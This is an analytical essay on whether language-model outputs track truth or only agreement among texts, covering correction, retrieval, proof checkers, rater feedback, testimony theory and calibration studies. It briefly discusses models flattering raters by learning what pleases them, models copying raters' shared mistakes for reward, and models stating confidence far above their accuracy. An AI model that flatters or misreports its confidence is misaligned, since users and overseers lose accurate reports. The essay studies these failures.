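$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here h is the situation of the person asking. The left side is the set of claims that person would read in the model's output, and the right side is the set an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human texts. An output that breaks the condition is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues note that a sound output can still be false, because the human set can already contain the falsehood. The 1890 model's statement about light is such a falsehood. It would pass their test, and a correction would have to come from outside both sets.

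### Inherited correction and live correction

Even if the defenders of reference are right that a model's words are about light, lead and Peano, that doesn't give the model a way to find its errors. Luke's message was about Peano, but it was wrong, and the history that connects his word to Peano gives him no way to discover his mistake.

Reynolds focuses on this gap. Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. They think his words refer to things outside, just as ours do. Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but points out that Izzy can't look at anything, measure it or try it out. The examples of Izzy and the octopus support opposite conclusions about reference, but Reynolds notes that in both cases nothing outside the text they receive can correct it.

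According to Reynolds, facts can constrain what a system writes in two ways. A "system" here is the model together with whatever tools, records, instruments and reviewers are connected to it for the task, so it may be able to check claims that the model alone can't. The first constraint is inherited through training, which passes on some of what people learned by looking, measuring, arguing and correcting each other, as preserved in their texts. The second is live, and requires a route by which a discrepancy that arises now can affect what the system is producing now. A system has *corrective control* if it can use such routes to detect and repair a new error.

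The value of inherited constraint depends on how people corrected the training texts. Editors revise propaganda carefully too, but to make it persuasive rather than accurate, and a model trained on it inherits those revisions. The corrections in the corpus of 1890 are unintentionally uneven. Generations of astronomers and physicists had corrected its figures for the speed of light against observations, but hardly anyone had yet tested the aether. A model also cannot inherit anything people discover after its training ends.

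### One number from two sources

Reynolds's main example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A model without tools might write it in a laboratory report because such reports usually contain numbers like that. A calibrated instrument might produce the same sentence by measuring the sample. The two sentences have the same meaning and truth conditions, and may both be true.

If the sample had contained twice as much lead, the instrument would have given a different reading, but the model, given the same prompt, would still have written numbers of the usual size. The instrument can also be wrong, for example if it has drifted and now reads 10% too high. Reynolds lists five features that correction needs, and a well-run laboratory can have all of them.

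1. *Target access.* The lead in the sample affects the reading.
2. *Detectability.* Every morning a technician measures a reference sample that contains 5.0 mg. Today the instrument shows 5.5.
3. *Independence.* Another laboratory prepared the reference sample with its own equipment. If the technician had prepared it with the faulty instrument, the same error would have affected both, and the check could have missed it.
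4. *Attribution.* She can trace the discrepancy to the instrument's scale.
5. *Uptake.* She divides the day's readings by 1.1, and the report changes from 3.2 mg to 2.9 mg.

If any of these is missing, the error stays. A monitor that raises correct alarms has only the first four if everybody ignores them. A value copied from yesterday's database came from a real measurement, but a change in today's sample can't alter it.

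Reynolds has not yet tested this analysis experimentally. He proposes to do so by giving a medical system access to records and to a measuring tool. The records should help mostly with questions that guidelines answer, and the tool with questions about a patient's present condition. He concedes that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more relevant information, predicts the same pattern. His five features would be justified only if they predicted results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than that theory does.

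### Code, records and measurements

A model that can run the programs it writes gets feedback whenever one crashes or fails a test. Passing shows only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested. For example, a program that identifies leap years by checking whether the year divides by 4 passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024. But it gets 1900 wrong, because century years are leap years only if they divide by 400. If the model had also written the tests using the same mistaken rule, it might have listed 1900 as a leap year, and the program would have passed that test too. The tests would have missed the error because they weren't independent of the program.

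Retrieval, which searches a collection and puts the results in the prompt, gives a model access to records, including ones written after its training ended. At best, it establishes only that a record makes a claim. Reynolds describes how it can fail to do even that, since an old index can return last year's record, a document split in the wrong place can yield half a record, and a match on wording can return a passage that only looks like the answer. Even when retrieval works, it only adds more text, and ten retrieved pages may all repeat one report. It corrects an error only if somebody has already found the error and written about it. For example, a model trained on texts from 1890 would soon learn from a modern library that physicists had since rejected the aether.

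A measurement can supply an answer that nobody has written down. A camera or microphone helps a model recognise objects, but Reynolds expects it to help much less with quantities, because a calibrated scale needs its own checks. Even a good measurement establishes only a value, within some margin of error. Michelson and Morley's result contradicted what physicists had expected of a stationary aether, but in 1889 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through it, which would hide the effect. Physicists needed more experiments and a better theory to correct the belief in a stationary aether.

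### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how many mathematicians believe the result.

Mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published the proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through a very large number of cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof and verified every step with a proof checker.

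In a corpus that ended in 1889, most texts that discussed Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem would have called it sound. A proof checker would still have rejected it, because one of its steps doesn't follow. It would also reject a language model's proof with such a flaw, however convincing the proof looked.

The certificate covers only the formal statement, so people still have to judge whether that statement matches the theorem mathematicians meant. Suppose whoever formalized the theorem had counted countries that meet only at a single point as neighbours. A round island divided like a pizza among five countries would then need five colours. The checker would have correctly accepted this as a disproof of the formal statement, but the original theorem would still be true. A certificate also depends on the axioms being acceptable and the checking software working. Certificates can't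 settle questions in physics, such as whether light needs a medium, because the axioms of mathematics don't determine the answers.

### Forecasts

A text written in May can't report what happened in August, so a forecast made in May about August is judged against an outcome that wasn't in anyone's corpus at the time. A common scoring rule, which pretraining also applies to next-token predictions, sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

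Someone who gave an event an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. For someone who gave it a 60% chance, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.92.

Researchers can score a language model's forecasts the same way they score a person's, by comparing them with what happened rather than with other forecasts. Agreement can still help to produce a forecast, since averaging the views of several forecasters often improves it.

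A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 70%, so forecasts have to be checked over many questions. Each question also needs a clear answer by a fixed date, and somebody has to establish that answer, often from published reports. A good record on elections and prices is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about ancient history, or about why things happen. Even a false theory can produce successful predictions. A physicist who believed in the aether and in FitzGerald's contraction would have correctly forecast that repetitions of Michelson and Morley's experiment would detect no motion through the aether.

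### When do human raters add more than agreement?

Post-training checks the model on far more subjects than any of these, because human raters can give an opinion on almost anything. Developers often ask them to reward truthful answers. But a rater who sees only the answer has to judge it by what she already believes, much of which she learned from teachers, books and the web. Rewarding the model for matching her therefore adds her opinion to the texts as one more source, with much more weight than most.

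Human ratings can still improve a model, since raters may reject a popular myth that the corpus repeats more often than its correction. But the standard is still agreement, now with the raters. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who can't have been experts on everything they read. A second model then learned to predict their preferences. This combines their opinions much as a vote does, so a mistake that most of them share survives.

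A model can also learn to predict approval very accurately, but approval is a separate fact from truth. Reynolds argues that a model flatters because it has learned what pleases the person rating it, so it does well by the standard it was trained on and badly by the one its users care about. When the raters' mistakes follow a pattern, Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies, and a model scores better by copying the mistakes than by correcting them.

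Raters can correct a model's factual errors when they check its claims. Suppose one rater sees only the sentence about 3.2 mg of lead, and another also has the laboratory's calibration log. The first can judge whether the number looks normal. The second knows that the instrument was reading 10% too high and will mark the sentence down even if the number looks normal, so her grade depends on the actual amount of lead. The same is true of raters who open the cited record, run the program or wait for the event. Such checks make Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that training selects for true answers much more plausible, because the facts can change the reward. Where a program can do the checking, as with unit tests and formal proofs, developers can leave out the rater.

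Training against a good check corrects a model only while the training runs, and only on what the check covers. Afterwards, what the model learned still shapes its answers, but the check no longer corrects new errors. The model may have become excellent at arithmetic, but it can't know what a laboratory measured this morning unless somebody connects it to the results. A user can correct a mistake during a chat, but the correction usually lasts only for that conversation because the model's parameters don't change. The next user may well get the same mistake.

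## What kind of evidence is a model's verdict that something is true?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually can't see what checks went into training it. She gets a verdict, perhaps with a level of confidence, and has to decide how much to believe it. She could treat it as a speaker's testimony, an instrument reading, or a summary of what other people have written.

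### A speaker's word

The assurance theory of testimony holds that a person who tells us it is raining takes responsibility for the truth of that claim, which gives us a reason to believe them. The Conversation illustrates the difference between trusting and merely relying. You might rightly feel betrayed if a friend you trusted to water your prizewinning tulips let them die, but you can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails.

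Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a model can't give this assurance. They follow the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it and accepting what follows from it. On their view, a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. Its output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it, and that person must then answer for it. The person needn't understand how the machine works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform reliably and that their peers respect their judgement.

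*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) defends the testimony account by pointing out that people already treat a chatbot's factual answers as testimony. They check the answers where they can, look for corroboration, and adjust their trust to the subject. But people do the same with a bathroom scale they suspect is wrong, so these habits don't show that the answers are testimony. Reynolds holds that a model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. An article in *Communications of the ACM* also raises the question of whether a testifier must know or believe the claim. The evidence that models have beliefs is fairly good only for simple facts.

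### An instrument's reading

We may rely on an instrument's reading, without asking the instrument to take responsibility for it, if we have good reason to think it reliable for this kind of quantity under these conditions. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, although the parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured. Sparrow and Flenady think a model's outputs are like these squawks.

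American law makes a similar distinction. The hearsay rule covers out-of-court statements by people, and Pace University explains that a breathalyser reading generally falls outside the rule because no person made a statement. Whether a chatbot's output also falls outside it is disputed.

The instrument account has the advantage that anyone can test it by comparing a model's verdicts with known answers. However, a breathalyser measures one quantity over a known range, while people ask a model about anything, in any wording. A model's good record on birthdays is therefore little reason to rely on it for questions about medicines. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both the testimony and the instrument label and proposes "technology-based beliefs" as a third label.

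Someone with a single question needs more than a source that is reliable on average. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that such a source can still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. It draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who is reliable and also gives some detectable sign of when to rely on him. For a model, the obvious sign is its stated confidence.

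### A summary of sources

If a model's verdict is a summary of its sources, we may rely on it when the summary is faithful and the sources are good and reasonably independent. This account fits well with both pretraining and the ease with which researchers implanted plausible false claims. It fits less well with models that combine facts no single writer knew, or that answer more accurately than any of their sources.

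A model is also a poor summary in that it has no reliable bibliography. Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a body of writing more consistently than it preserves the source of a claim or the known reasons for doubting it. A reader therefore can't easily work out how many independent sources a verdict is based on, or whether she has already read them.

If a reader knows nothing else about the subject, the model's track record is her best guide to how much weight to give its verdict. A reader who has already studied the subject also needs to know how much of what she read influenced the verdict.

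### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a painter was in Rome in June 1650. She then reads three books by authors who investigated independently, and all three authors conclude that he was there. If such authors are right two-thirds of the time, each book doubles the odds, raising them from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%.

She then asks a model that learned about the painter only from the same three books, and it answers "true". Let p be the claim, S what the books say about it, and M the model's answer. Bayes' rule gives

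$$\frac{P(p \mid S, M)}{P(\neg p \mid S, M)} = \frac{P(p \mid S)}{P(\neg p \mid S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid p, S)}{P(M \mid \neg p, S)}$$

If the model only repeats what the books agree on, with these books it would answer "true" wherever the painter had been. That makes both probabilities in the last fraction 1, so her belief should stay at 89%.

When three such books agree, a model that repeats them is right eight times in nine, so somebody who had read none of them could properly go from 1:1 to 8:1 based on the model's output. But if our reader multiplies by 8 again, she counts the books twice and reaches 64:1, or 98.5%. She has mistakenly used the model's general reliability, P(M | p) / P(M | ¬p), which leaves out S. Even if she had read only two of the books, a model that reported the majority view would have added nothing, because two out of three already make a majority.

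Now suppose the model points out a connection between two books that neither their authors nor the reader had made. One book mentions that the painter finished a letter on 12 June 1650. Another, in a chapter about the post, lists that letter among those a courier collected in Rome the same day. The reader judges that such a match would be ten times as likely if the painter was in Rome as if he wasn't, allowing for wrong dates. The odds that he was there become 80:1, a probability of 98.8%. A perfect reasoner would have made the connection while reading, so the model has supplied reasoning, not new evidence. The factor of ten comes from the letter, which she can check in the books.

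A bare "true" is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model found a decisive clue, which would have led it to the right answer either way, and that otherwise it repeats the books. It would then answer "true" with probability 1 if the painter was in Rome and 0.8 if he wasn't, so that answer multiplies the odds that he was there by only 1.25.

| What the reader does after reading the books | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
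|---|---|---|
| Treats the answer as a repetition | 1 | 88.9% |
| Allows a 20% chance of an unseen, decisive inference | 1.25 | 90.9% |
| Wrongly treats the model as a fresh source | 8 | 98.5% |
| Checks the inference about the letter | 10 | 98.8% |

Counting the same evidence twice leaves her almost exactly as confident as the real discovery does. Readers seldom know which texts a model was trained on, but the more widely they have read on a subject, the more overlap they should expect between those texts and their own reading, and the less the model's verdict alone should change their confidence.

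### Are answers given with 80% confidence right 80% of the time?

A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, but a model can show confidence in several ways. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish between a model's probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and signs such as hedging or refusing to answer. These can disagree, and a chat user normally doesn't see the probabilities. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

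Models are often well calibrated after pretraining. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When models with no post-training answered directly, this confidence closely matched their accuracy on nearly every test, even for small models.

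Their explanation starts from the training penalty. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to its top answer on each of a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, and pretraining tends to find such simple improvements. This correction requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. Step-by-step reasoning removes that ability, and it did disrupt calibration in mathematics.

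Post-training on feedback also often worsens calibration, usually by making models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model. The version trained further on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones did not. The usual training loss penalises misplaced confidence, while preference training isn't guaranteed to do so.

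Recent models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person tested, but five models scored worse than this guessing strategy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

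The same two leading models look badly calibrated on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-written questions, chosen partly because earlier models failed them. In its February 2026 results, confidence and accuracy typically differed by 50 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of that gap, since one 2025 investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, the top model answers 54.8% correctly with a gap of 39 points, while the runner-up answers 46.5% correctly with a gap of 20.

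In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After exclusions, 87 conjectures remained.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
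| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated chances implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Letting it choose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many where the model overestimates its chances. The stated chances were still useful for ranking, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

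Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured how well the stated confidence of 33 models separated correct answers from wrong ones in different subjects. On applied and professional questions, correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 75% of the time on average, counting ties as half, where 50% is chance. In natural science and formal reasoning, the figure was about 66%. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since the models made the most mistakes on the applied questions. The pattern holds on average across models, but individual results were too unstable to show in which subjects a particular model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones well.

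*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty", and that a precise number can lead users to trust an answer too much.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't distinguish truth from agreement among a model's training texts. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 claims, and five are false. The model is calibrated on these claims, but all five could be errors that its texts share, such as the belief that the aether exists. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation predicts calibration against the answers that texts give, so a model trained on texts from 1890 could be well calibrated against an 1890 answer key and still assign high confidence to false claims about light.

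### Do models keep "people believe it" apart from "it is so"?

A good summary can report a belief without endorsing it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 24 models with 13,000 questions. Some asked, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's 2025 summary, models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. With "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6%.

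The models mostly seem to have answered whether the belief was true, not whether the person held it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave similar questions to ten open models. When a model's written reasoning checked whether the belief was true, the model acknowledged the false belief only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% otherwise. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models could usually report the belief, but they tended to correct the person instead. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models.

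In these failures, the models' verdict on X overrode what the user had plainly stated, which is the opposite of treating belief as truth. This is some evidence against the crudest version of the summary account, in which a model can't tell a report of opinion from a fact. But modern texts contradict the false claims in such tests, so the models may have been checking those claims against a wider agreement among texts.

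### Can a reader gain knowledge from a source with no concept of truth?

Reliabilists, following the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. A justified belief can be knowledge if it is also true, and not merely by luck. The source needn't understand anything. A cook can know from a thermometer that the oven is at 180°C, even though the thermometer has no concept of heat. On this view, a reader who believes a model's correct verdict about chemistry can know it if asking the model about chemistry mostly leads to true beliefs, even if the model only follows agreement among its texts.

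In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour objected with the example of Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that Norman doesn't know this, because he has no reason to think the belief is likely to be true. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot answers, without knowing how often it is right, is in much the same position.

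A user can avoid Norman's position by learning how often the model is right on questions like hers. We can learn from Brandom's parrot that something is red in the same way, because we know the parrot is reliable. This works even if the model has no concept of truth, but the user needs evidence about the model.

It is hard to say which questions are "like hers". The process that produced her belief could be described as asking a model, asking a model about physics, or asking a model about a theory that nearly everyone accepts and hardly anyone has tested. Each has a different success rate, and reliabilists disagree about how to choose between them. A reader in 1890 might have checked a model on thousands of statements about chemistry and astronomy and found it nearly always right. That record would have justified her in believing its verdict that the aether existed, though her belief would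 have been false and so not knowledge. But she would have had almost no record of the model's accuracy on widely accepted theories that hardly anyone had tested.
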